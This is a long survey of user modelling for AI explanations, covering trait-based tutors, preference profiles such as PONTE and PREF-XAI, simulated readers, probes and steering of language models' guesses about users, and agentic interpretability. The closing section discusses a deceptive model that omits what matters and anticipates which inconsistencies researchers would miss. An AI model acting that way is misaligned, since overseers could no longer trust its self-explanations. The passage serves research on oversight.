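Measuring traits takes time. Chambers used 31 questions for three traits. Nimmo and colleagues point out that a long questionnaire is worthwhile only for a system people use repeatedly, and that few explainable systems for the public are used that way. Shorter tests are less precise. Nimmo's and Conati's groups both used one with only two questions per trait, and Bahel and colleagues counted anyone who scored below 5.5 out of 7 as low in conscientiousness. Changing one answer by a single step can move a student across that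 line.

A system could also infer traits from behaviour, and Conati and colleagues report preliminary results for several. They used eye movements to classify need for cognition as high or low with 67% accuracy, but this took most of the session and is below the 71% needed in the loan and hiring example. For reading proficiency, accuracy was 68% after 30 seconds of eye tracking. Conscientiousness was the most promising, with 85% accuracy from about two minutes of recorded actions in tasks that usually last more than 15 minutes.

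Inferring traits spares users a questionnaire but creates a privacy problem. People can refuse to answer questions, but they may never notice that a program is estimating their conscientiousness from their clicks. Employers might want that estimate. An estimate of neuroticism is even more sensitive, because the trait's components include anxiety and depression. If a tutor accurately explained why a page had opened by itself, some students would learn that it had rated them as careless and averse to thinking. If the tutor needs only a setting for whether to open the page, it can store that setting and delete the test scores.

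Trait labels also carry the risks of Rich's stereotypes, because one clue determines how the system treats a person. All 16 students who used the original tutor in the second study were low in both traits, yet 7 opened the explanations without encouragement. Withholding information because of a label is worse than offering too much. Conati's group suggests that a tutor might withdraw explanations from highly conscientious students, although the evidence that explanations harm them is thin. Under Chambers's scheme, if two applicants were refused an important loan, a neurotic introvert who was anxious about AI would get a written explanation, while a calm extrovert who was comfortable with AI would get a picture, though both have as much reason to want to know why.

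A tutor can avoid most of these problems by responding to what students do. Bahel and colleagues suggest opening the explanation automatically at first, then letting students choose whether to open it once their attention declines. In their experiment, most students looked at the first page for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, and for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on. The tutor would need to record only how long each student looks at the page, and the same rule would work for students who score high on both traits.

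## Explaining a prediction: what readers prefer and how they reason

A system can ask users what kind of explanation they would like instead of testing their personality. Several recent systems do this when explaining a classifier's output on tabular data, a common task in explainable AI. A classifier sorts cases into classes, and in tabular data each case is a row of named values, like Joyce Acorn's age and symptoms. Other programs simulate how a user would reason with an explanation. These two kinds of user model can lead to different explanations, because users don't always prefer the explanations that help them.

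### Weights and rules

Suppose a classifier labels wines good or poor, and one wine has an alcohol content of 13, a vinegar taint of 0.4 and a sulphate level of 0.8. An explanation by *feature weights* gives the number by which to multiply each value. If the weights were 2, −10 and 5, with a fixed adjustment of −24, the wine would score

2 × 13 − 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8 − 24 = 2,

and any score above zero means "good". An explanation by *rules* uses thresholds instead: if alcohol is above 11, vinegar taint below 0.56 and sulphates above 0.5, the wine is good. Several such rules can form a decision tree, which the user follows from the top, one comparison at a time. Both forms usually simplify a classifier that is too complicated to show.

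*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores only which of three groups the user belongs to: machine-learning engineers, experts in the subject, or non-technical users. For each prediction, it runs two methods that produce weights and one that produces a rule, then selects one using measures such as how closely each follows the classifier. A language model then writes up the result for the user's group. The profile therefore affects the wording, while the choice between weights and rules depends on the case. A language model, rather than people, rated the explanations on a satisfaction questionnaire, with averages between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for every group and method.

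### Preferences as four numbers

PONTE, which Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) introduced, has a user model that can change. It stores four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Technicality:** from everyday language to exact figures and specialist terms.
- **Verbosity:** from telegraphic statements to flowing prose.
- **Depth:** from separate facts about each feature to an account of how they interact.
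- **Actionability:** from describing the decision to recommending steps that would change it.

The starting values come from a stereotype, such as "patient" or "clinician". When the user comments on an explanation, a language model translates the comment into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each number, and PONTE updates its profile s:

new s = s + 0.2Δ, cut off at 0 and 1.

For example, a patient's profile might start at 0.1 for technicality, 0.5 for verbosity, 0.4 for depth and 0.6 for actionability. She writes that there are still too many figures and asks what she could do about her risk. If the language model translates this as −1 for technicality and +1 for actionability, technicality falls to 0, the minimum, and actionability rises to 0.8. One comment can change a number by at most 0.2, so misreading a single comment has a limited effect.

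The profile doesn't record why she objected to the figures. She may dislike numbers, or she may not have understood these. PONTE lowers technicality in either case, but if she didn't understand the figures, she needs them explained, and a plainer text might leave them out.

PONTE checks each text before the user sees it. The language model must tag every number so that an ordinary program can compare it with the output of the explanation method. PONTE also checks that the text mentions every feature that would have to change for a different outcome. A separate language model call scores the style on the four scales. If the style is too far from the profile, PONTE rejects the text and generates a new version, up to ten times. It can also retrieve passages from medical or financial literature to support claims that go beyond the numbers.

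Vineis and colleagues tried this on predictions of diabetes and loan default. Even without the checks, the language models got the figures right in 96 to 99% of texts. The checks improved style the most. On the diabetes data, the smaller of the two models matched the requested profile in 39% of texts without the checks and 94% with them. However, a text with correct figures can still explain the prediction incorrectly. For example, a text that presented Joyce's percentages as shares of her risk could pass the numerical check.

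The tests with people were small. Three evaluators played assigned roles and commented on texts until the profile matched the role, which took about two rounds when it worked. Another 17 people read texts written for roles such as a patient or a bank officer, and rated each text low, medium or high on the four scales. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the intended level, they scored 0.86 for technicality and 0.69 for depth. Random answers would score between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on the intended levels, so people could hardly tell a deep explanation from a shallow one. The second study did not adapt texts to the readers' own preferences, and neither study tested whether anyone understood the predictions better.

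### Learning preferences from a ranking

People may find it hard to say how much they value depth or brevity, but they can say which of two explanations they prefer. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to choose among rules. For a given prediction, the program collects all the rules that fit the case and lead to the classifier's answer. The user ranks some of them, and the program looks for weights that reproduce the ranking. It values each rule as

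the weights of the features it mentions + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × length.

*Support* is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule and have the predicted outcome. *Confirmation* measures how much more often the rule's conditions hold in cases with that outcome than in other cases. *Length* is the number of conditions as a fraction of the maximum. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

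In the worked example, a classifier has labelled a breast tumour benign, and a simulated user ranks 10 of the 15 rules that fit. The program finds weights of 0.227 for cell size, 0.192 for normal nucleoli, 0.143 for cell shape and 0.180 for confirmation. Bare nuclei, support and length get 0. The table shows these weights applied to three of the rules.

| Features in the rule | User's ranking | Confirmation | Value |
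|---|---|---|---|
| Cell size, cell shape, bare nuclei | 1st | 0.852 | 0.227 + 0.143 + 0 + 0.153 = 0.52 |
| Cell shape, bare nuclei, normal nucleoli | 2nd | 0.818 | 0.143 + 0 + 0.192 + 0.147 = 0.48 |
| Cell size, bare nuclei, normal nucleoli | Not ranked | 0.798 | 0.227 + 0 + 0.192 + 0.144 = 0.56 |

The main difference between the first two rules is that one mentions cell size and the other normal nucleoli, so the ranking suggests that the user values cell size more. The third rule combines the two features with the highest weights. The program ranks it first, although the user never ranked it, and it is also first in the simulated user's true order. Over all 15 rules, the program's order differs from the true one by only three swaps of adjacent rules. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.94, where 1 means identical orders, but the article reports 0.41.

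The weights are less accurate than the ranking. The simulated user cared most about short rules, with a true weight of 0.157, but the program gave length no weight. Twelve of the 15 rules have three conditions, so the ranking contained little evidence about length. The program also inferred that the user cared about confirmation, when the user actually cared about support. The two measures are proportional in this example, so no ranking could distinguish them. A system that told the user "you care about confirmation" would be wrong, and it could also choose badly when both short and long rules are available to explain a prediction.

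Many sets of weights usually fit a ranking. The program can choose the set that separates the ranked rules most clearly, as it did here, or average 10,000 sets that fit. In tests with simulated users, on data about bank customers, phone customers and home loans, averaging generally came slightly closer to the users' true order. The simulated users had random weights in the same formula that the program uses, so the tests don't show whether real preferences follow that formula. Greco and colleagues recommend asking users to rank 7 to 12 rules. That is a lot of reading to explain one prediction, and is worthwhile mainly if the weights also apply to later predictions, which the experiments did not test.

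### A simulated reader with a memory

PONTE and PREF-XAI store what a user wants to read, but not what the user can do after reading it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) address this in *Rules or Weights?* with CoXAM, a program that simulates people reasoning with weights or rules. They based it on interviews with 24 students, who thought aloud while doing two tasks. In the *forward* task, the students predicted the classifier's answer. In the *counterfactual* task, they changed one feature to get a different answer. With the weights in the wine example, lowering alcohol by slightly more than 1 would change the answer, because the score would fall from 2 to below 0.

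The students used three strategies for the forward task. When shown weights, some multiplied and added roughly, concentrating on the largest terms. Others ignored the numbers and relied on a general sense of which way each feature pushes the answer. When shown rules, students followed the decision tree. CoXAM includes these three strategies and four more for the counterfactual task, one of which is to repeat an earlier change.

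CoXAM's memory holds each weight as a separate item. A tree takes more items, because the feature, the threshold and each branch at every step are all separate. Each item has an activation,

ln(Σ t⁻⁰·⁵) − mismatches + noise,

where the sum covers every past use of the item and t is the number of seconds since that use. Mismatches count the ways in which the item differs from what the simulated reader is trying to recall. A matching item used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29 before noise, while one used once, 100 seconds ago, has ln(0.1) = −2.30. If the threshold for recall is −1, the reader remembers the first and not the second.

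To choose a strategy, CoXAM weighs the chance of a right answer against the time it takes:

value = chance of being right − γ × seconds,

where γ is the cost of a second to this reader. In simulations with both kinds of explanation of the wine data, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and the general-sense strategy 11.1. If γ is 0.02, the two seconds saved are worth 0.04, so the reader follows the tree unless the other strategy is at least four percentage points more likely to succeed. CoXAM learns which strategies tend to pay off through trial and error, starting on other datasets.

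The main study had 340 participants and a reported total of 27,600 trials. Participants saw weights, rules or a mixture, for either wine or mushroom data, and did 40 trials of each task. They could see the explanation in some trials and relied on memory in others. The explanations matched the classifier in 90% of cases, so someone who followed one perfectly would score about 90% on the forward task. Guessing would give 50%.

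Participants who could see the rules predicted the classifier's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both. Participants given weights showed no significant drop. They did better from memory than the rules group on wine (72.3% against 63.9%), but worse on mushrooms when the explanations were in view (65.6% against 78.7%). They were also more successful at changing the classifier's answer on wine (43.6% against 26.8%), but there was no significant difference on mushrooms.

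CoXAM attributes the drop to the chain of recollections needed to follow a tree from memory. A path with three comparisons involves three features, three thresholds, three branches and a final label. If a reader had an independent 0.9 probability of recalling each of these ten items, they would recall the whole path only 35% of the time. Readers can also mix up parts of a tree. One interviewed student compared a value with 0.56, a threshold from elsewhere in the tree, instead of 0.72. Readers who forget the numbers can still keep a general sense that alcohol counts in a wine's favour, and this sense improves with practice.

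These results describe only people who could read the display, since another 300 failed a comprehension check and did not take part. The results suggest that a system should find out whether users will still have the explanation when they make the decision. A clinician who consults the display for every patient doesn't need to remember a tree, but a student learning to judge cases alone does.

### Readers who ignore the explanation

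*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same team, uses a similar approach to study explanations that show how much each feature counted in a single prediction. It compares *importance* explanations, which show only that, with *attribution* explanations, which also show which answer each feature favoured. The simulated reader remembers earlier cases and gives more weight to recent ones or ones similar to the new case. Depending on its strategy, it adds up the features' contributions, compares only the features that the explanation marks as important, looks for patterns in the importance scores alone, or ignores the explanation and compares a few features of its own choosing.

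The team fitted these strategies to the answers of 335 people on three datasets. When participants were shown attribution, adding up was the only strategy that fitted them, except for those whose answers looked random. When they were shown importance, adding up fitted only 37 to 39% of sessions, and ignoring the explanation fitted 22 to 35%. It would be useful for a user model to distinguish people who add up from people who ignore the explanation, because those who ignore it don't need more detail about the features. Showing them which way each feature pushes the prediction might help more.

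CoAX reproduces group averages very well, with a correlation of .99 between the accuracy of simulated and real people across the conditions. It matches individuals less closely. Based on the published fit, CoAX gave a typical probability of about 73% to the answers people chose with attribution, 68% with importance and 63% without an explanation, compared with 50% for random guessing. The equivalent figure for CoXAM on the forward task is about 60%. These figures overstate how well both programs predict people's answers, because the researchers used the same answers to adjust the settings and to measure the fit. For attribution, a small neural network did better than CoAX on a measure that penalises adjustable settings.

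### From simulated readers to one real user

Both programs are mainly tools for designers, who can try an explanation on simulated readers before paying for a study with people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and say that these must still be tested with real users. Using such a program to adapt explanations to one person would take several more steps.

The system would first need that person's answers. The researchers fitted CoXAM to 40 forward trials per participant and CoAX to 18 answers at a time, and few users would do so many exercises before reading an explanation. Even 40 answers reveal little about an individual. Suppose someone's accuracy drops from 75% with rules in view to 64% from memory. With 20 trials of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. The system would learn more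 from cases in which the strategies lead to different answers.

Next, researchers would have to show that settings fitted to someone's early answers predict their later ones. The system could then simulate that person with each explanation and show them the one that worked best in the simulation. The simulated readers would also need to know about the subject. CoXAM's participants saw mushrooms labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that they couldn't use what they already knew, but a physician reading a cancer prediction has years of experience and may disagree with the classifier.

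Until then, the group results may be more useful than an individual fit. A designer can apply CoXAM's finding about memory without estimating anyone's recall threshold, just by knowing whether the user will have the explanation at hand later.

### Liking an explanation and judging better with it

People can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with an informative one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security payments. After each practice problem, one group read an informative explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. A second group read an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none. On a later test without help, the choices of the three groups were off by an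 average of 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 years, respectively. The group given informative explanations did clearly better than the group given empty ones, but both were equally satisfied with the program that had explained the answers. A system that chose explanations based on this kind of satisfaction would therefore not favour the informative ones.

The wording of the question matters, though. People who made smaller errors on the test tended to agree more that the explanations had helped them understand (r = −.32 between agreement and error). Their enjoyment of the program was almost unrelated to their errors (r = −.07).

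Fluent text may have a similar problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people found prose versions of standard explanations more convincing in at least 90% of cases. In the paper's own experiment, 320 people predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Adding a language model's written explanation to its prediction did not make their decisions more accurate, but they followed the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. Unlike PONTE's texts, these explanations came from the model that had made the predictions and were not checked against a separate explanation method. Such checks might remove some errors, but a well-written text could still make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

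Explanations can also take attention away from the decision. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that experts welcomed explanations of suggested changes to a shift plan, but the explanations did not lead them to accept more suggestions or feel more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Users of the board-game explainer SNAPE-PM showed the opposite mismatch, learning more without being more satisfied. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews further mismatches, including a case in which people preferred and trusted an interface that led to worse performance.

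Only one of these studies tested a system that balances preference and performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had people direct a simulated car through a city with an assistant whose advice was wrong about 30% of the time. In a first study, 30 participants liked explanations in sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images. But they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had missed.

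For a second study with 60 people, the team built an assistant that keeps two sets of probabilities for choosing a form of explanation. One favours what the user has liked (P), and the other favours what has led the user to good decisions (T). The assistant mixes them as

λP + (1 − λ)T,

where λ is high if it expects the user to take the right turn and low if it expects a mistake. Suppose P gives sentences 0.6 and trees 0.1, while T gives sentences 0.3 and trees 0.5. If λ is 0.8, the mixture gives sentences 0.54 and trees 0.18. If λ falls to 0.2, trees lead by 0.42 to 0.36.

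People accepted wrong advice less often with the balanced assistant than with one that followed only their preferences (p = .02), and they needed fewer extra steps (p = .04). They gave the preference-following assistant more positive feedback while driving, but afterwards they didn't rate it as better at meeting their preferences. The balanced assistant was not significantly better than one that always used sentences, so a good fixed choice did about as well here. The balanced assistant also had access to the right turn at every junction. Real systems lack this information, and a system that had it could simply correct its wrong advice.

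A more practical way to combine the two kinds of user model would be to rule out explanations that are unlikely to work for the user's purpose, then choose among the rest by the user's preferences. On the wine data, someone who likes rules but will have to judge later bottles from memory should probably get weights. If they can keep the explanation in view, they could have rules, because the study reported no clear difference between the two forms in that case. The system would need a record of which situation the user is in, which neither PONTE's four numbers nor PREF-XAI's weights provide.

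## Language models as explainers: from conversation context to an explicit user model

A chatbot built on a language model can adapt an explanation without the rules and tables that earlier explainers needed. If a medical student asks what Joyce Acorn's 31.9% means and mentions being in first year, the reply will probably suit a beginner, even though no programmer wrote a stereotype for first-year students. The chatbot can hold information about the student in three places.

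| Place | Example | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The remark about being in the first year | Until the conversation ends | The user |
| A written profile or memory | "Medical student, prefers short answers" | Until someone changes or deletes it | Anyone with access to the record |
| Activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text | A pattern typical of conversations with young people | The model recomputes it for every reply | Researchers who can open up the model |

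In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) say that a language model has an implicit model of the user when it simply takes account of what the user said earlier. An explicit model would be an organised record of what the user has understood and what they still find confusing. Only the explicit kind meets Kass and Finin's definition of a user model, since an implicit guess is visible only through its effects.

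### Explaining from the conversation alone

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) tested how well a language model keeps track of a user without an explicit user model. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is well behind the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a newer model.

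The 277 participants talked to the model for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. For some of them, the model was prompted only to act as an explainer. For the others, it was also prompted to find out what the user didn't know (*monitoring*) and to adjust its help accordingly (*scaffolding*), with both terms defined in the prompt.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
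|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding after | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions on applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Users' rating of monitoring, scaffolding and similar behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the last row shows a significant difference between the prompts. Participants noticed that the model was trying to involve them, but they didn't learn measurably more. Self-rated understanding rose by 1.3 points with either prompt. The researchers gave the knowledge tests only after the conversation, to avoid revealing the questions beforehand, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned.

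The detailed prompt made the model ask more questions, and users replied with more statements and explanations of their own, but the model's replies still averaged 12 sentences. In the nine conversations the researchers read closely, users often had to volunteer what they had and hadn't understood before the model took it into account. The model tended to lecture, particularly when the topic was black holes.

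The clearest test of scaffolding is how the model responded after a user signalled confusion. Users did so in only 14 conversations with the detailed prompt, about one in ten. The researchers measured the difficulty of the model's explanations before and after, using an index based on long sentences and long words. Difficulty fell by 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. Overall it fell by 7%, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the model may not have simplified anything. Simpler wording is also only one way to help. A Quarto player who thinks each player owns a set of pieces needs a correction, which might well be harder to read.

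Scores on the factual test were slightly more spread out with the detailed prompt (a standard deviation of 16.6 points versus 15.6), and the researchers think this is a sign that the prompt helped some people and not others. But chance could easily produce a difference this small.

### Judging what a beginner can do

To adjust an explanation to beginners, a model has to know what they find hard. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether language models know this, using recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems in a tutoring program. The recordings cover 630 steps.

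The researchers first asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to continue a student's thoughts as a novice would. Its continuations were long, orderly and close to expert solutions. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step, then reconstructed the whole calculation. Real students jumped around much more from one remark to the next.

The second task was to estimate the student's chance of getting the next step right. Students got about 36% of steps right. Given only the student's last remark, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance at 69% on average. When it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average rose to 83%. Its AUC was 0.53 with the short context and 0.57 with the long one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Human tutors also overestimate learners, but here more information about the student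 made the overestimate worse.

The model's estimates were nevertheless stable when the researchers repeated the task (r ≈ .77). *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) uses stability to compare methods of judging a user's expertise, by presenting the same query several times and checking whether the judgment changes. Stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful judgment, since a program that called every user "competent" would be perfectly consistent.

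Borchers and colleagues used deliberately simple prompts, and one result suggests that the wording matters. When they asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, the model predicted success on 42% of steps with the short context and 56% with the long one. These figures are much closer to the actual success rate, but the model was still hardly better at identifying which steps would go wrong.

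### Reading and changing a guess in the activations

The failures in conversation may occur either because the model forms no useful representation of the user or because it forms one and doesn't use it. Researchers can investigate which by examining the model's internals.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in each of its layers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed that the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 2023 model, contain guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. They took conversations in which a language model had played users with known characteristics, added an unfinished sentence to each, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They then trained a *linear probe*, a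 simple classifier that scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, as in the wine example. The answer with the highest score is the model's guess.

The same weights can change the guess. If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights for one answer, then

new h = h + N × w

raises the score for that answer, and N controls by how much. Suppose there were just two activations, 1 and 2, and the weights for "older adult" were 2 and −1. The score would be 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. With N = 0.5, the activations become 2 and 1.5, and the score rises to 2.5. The model continues from the altered numbers and writes as if for an older person. Researchers call this *steering*.

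Chen and colleagues put both techniques into a dashboard, TalkTuner, which displays the model's guesses about the user during a conversation and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the guesses were right 78% of the time, and less often for women. The Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025) describes how easily the guesses can change. A greeting might shift the estimated age from child to adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult.

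In those training conversations, the simulated users had mostly revealed who they were through stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates to control separately what users said about themselves and whether they talked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a particular group. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

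When users said nothing about themselves, the models often inferred an identity from the topics alone. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. Stating one's identity helped, but not always. Rich's stereotypes let a direct statement override a default, but when users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama 3.1 gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

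Asking the models directly rarely revealed what they had assumed about a user. They named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?". But when a user who had discussed interests stereotypically linked to one group asked for a story about visiting a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, propose a stricter test of whether a read-out has found the guess that the model acts on. They define a *revealed belief* as what the model's answers to further questions imply about the user. For example, if the model directs someone to an office in Tokyo to renew a driving licence, its revealed belief is that they live in Japan. A good read-out should match revealed beliefs, even mistaken ones, and changing the read-out should change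 later answers. They trained a second language model to answer ordinary questions about Llama 3.1's activations. On real conversations, this second model named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly, and it matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time.

### Expertise, and explanations steered towards a group

Gender and race are of little use to an explainer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) looks for expertise instead, using simulated research discussions between partners at four levels. The model encodes the partner's expertise some way before it begins to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) similarly finds that models represent users' intentions more reliably than they act on them. If this also holds for confusion, a chatbot that ignores a puzzled user may already represent the confusion and need to make better use of it. A system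 can also gather more evidence. Like SNAPE-PM, *ExPerT* (2026) draws on how people type, which it combines with the wording of the query to estimate their expertise and adjust the answer to it.

Steering can push a model to act on what it represents. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth, 2026) tests this for eleven groups, including biologists, philosophers and game developers. The researchers used a language model to list features of style and knowledge in answers that members of each group had posted in online forums, such as "The author includes code snippets". They then recorded a model's activations for each feature and for its negation, and took the difference. Each group's steering vector is a weighted sum of these differences for its five most typical style features and five most typical knowledge features.

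Nine experts rated explanations that Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote for their own group. On a five-point scale, they rated the steered explanations as better tailored than those from a prompt that only named the group (4.17 against 3.12), but less plausible (3.87 against 4.56) and less helpful (3.64 against 4.03).

The problem is clear in the answers to a question about how DNA works. The unsteered model described bases, genes and proteins, and added a sentence about games at the end. The steered model compared DNA to a game's code, then went on to functions, player input and the value of commenting code. A game developer would have found this familiar and learned almost nothing about DNA. What the user already knows should determine how an explanation starts, but here it replaced the subject being explained.

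### TARS: a questionnaire and a prompt

The simplest explicit user model for a language model is a few lines of text in the prompt. *TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that uses such a model to explain code inside a code editor. Developers first fill in a questionnaire about their expertise, role and preferred style. When they select some code, TARS sends it to a language model with this profile and relevant passages from the project's documentation. TARS then checks the format of the reply, has the model critique the explanation, and requests a new version if the explanation is rated wrong or inadequate.

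The team describes TARS as having a "theory of mind", the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. But the profile doesn't record what the developer believes about the code, and nothing the developer does afterwards changes it. The team chose a fixed profile partly for speed, since working out the developer's state of mind during the conversation would take extra model calls.

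In the experiment, 18 practitioners, researchers and students worked out what four pieces of Java code did and wrote explanations of them. They could use TARS for two of the pieces and no AI for the other two. TARS ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025.

| | With TARS | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 224 seconds | 304 seconds |
| Explanations judged fully correct | 7 | 4 |
| Explanations judged incorrect | 2 | 3 |

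The 26% time saving is not statistically significant (p = .085). Even if it is real, the profile may not have caused it, because any explanation of the code might have saved time compared with none. Todisco and colleagues also report a lower workload than when working by hand, but participants rated workload only for TARS, and the analysis compares those ratings with the scale's midpoint.

Participants agreed that the explanations suited them (3.92 out of 5), but they had just filled in a questionnaire about themselves and had no other version to compare. Some noticed that the amount of detail didn't match what they had asked for. PONTE's style check is designed to catch this kind of mismatch. A better test would give some participants TARS with their own profile and others TARS with a stranger's.

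### Remembering a user between sessions

A profile is more valuable if it lasts, because the user doesn't have to start again each time. Spillner and colleagues proposed an agent that uses memory in this way. In their example, a household robot has put a birthday cake outside on the patio, and its owner asks why. "It needs to stay cool" is true but probably useless, since she knows that about cakes. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cooler today than it was all week. The robot would check its record of earlier conversations for evidence that she knows either fact, and mention the one more likely to be new to her. She might also know both and object to keeping a cake on the patio, in which case the robot should change what it does.

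The memory features of commercial chatbots are less specific. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) argue in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* that these features cannot yet serve as a model of an audience, because they may not separate what users know from what they misunderstand. They give this as a reason for further research and don't test it. A note that the medical student "has discussed the percentages in Joyce's explanation" would illustrate the problem, since it fits both a student who understood the percentages and one who took them for shares of the risk.

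Long conversations are also a problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite tests in which models retrieved facts from long texts very well but struggled with simple reasoning about them, and in which accuracy fell as more turns separated a fact from the question about it. In their own experiment, after six rounds of neutral small talk, the probe for OLMo 2 gave the user's stated age group in only 67% of conversations. Changes in the user make the task harder. If a user preferred charts in spring and prefers sentences now, the record contains both statements, and the model has to retrieve the newer one and recognise that it replaces the older.

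Entries about what a user knows can also go out of date without the user telling the system. Suppose a chatbot notes that the student doesn't know the 3% threshold for referral, and the student has a 10% chance of learning it each month. The note has a 53% chance of still being right after six months and a 28% chance after a year. A system that stores the date with each entry can lower its confidence as the entry ages, and ask again when the entry matters.

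A user model can also become outdated when facts about the world change. If a new guideline moved the threshold to 2%, the student would still believe the old figure, so the entry "knows the threshold" would be wrong. A chatbot that relied on it would leave out the fact the student most needed. The system therefore has to recheck what it has recorded as known whenever its own facts change, as well as update the model from what the user says.

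### Letting users see and correct the record

Users can repair some of these errors if they can see them. A written profile seems to make this easy because anyone can read and edit it. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines what such edits do inside a model that recommends products from a written description of the user's taste. Edits shifted the model's activations smoothly in a consistent direction. But the activations grouped users by the wording of their profiles, and among 1,500 people who mostly reviewed romance, crime or action, the groups matched actual taste no better than chance. Rephrasing a profile without changing its meaning might therefore change the recommendations.

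Deleting information is harder than correcting it. When users had stated their identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back towards it, and the stated group came out as the most likely in over 77% of conversations despite the stereotyped topics. When users had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Removing a line from a written memory may not last either, because the model can make the same guess again from the next conversation.

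Users are the best judges of their goals, their preferences and who they are, but they can't reliably check entries about their own misunderstandings. A student who mistakes the percentages for shares will disagree with the entry "misreads the percentages", so an explainer would do better to check that kind of entry with a question that tests the student's understanding.

### Agentic interpretability

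Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to use models of the user more ambitiously, to help people understand the AI model itself. *Interpretability* research tries to work out how AI models function, usually by examining their internals. In *agentic interpretability*, the model helps by building up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands over a conversation of many turns, and using it to guide its explanations. It also acts unprompted, for instance by clarifying something before the user asks.

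Kim and colleagues argue that without a user model, a language model can only guess what someone needs or say everything, which may work for simple ideas but becomes inefficient for complicated ones. They also value people's understanding for its own sake, because they expect AI to acquire knowledge that no human has. Kim and other researchers have already taught chess grandmasters new concepts found in the program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that talks with a player, finds out that the player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone.

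Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave out exactly what matters, so for high-stakes uses such as checking a model for hidden goals, they recommend methods that examine its internals directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter parts of the model while it explains what is happening. A lying model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence it doesn't control, which could expose some lies. But this works only if the researchers know what effect each alteration should have, and a model with an accurate picture of the researchers would also be able to predict which inconsistencies they were likely to miss.

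Even an honest language model may have little to report about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what language models say about themselves is generic. The models that denied having any idea of the user's race, then wrote about K-pop, were not necessarily lying, since they may have learned to decline such questions. In both cases the user would form a poor mental model of the system, even if the explanation suited them well.

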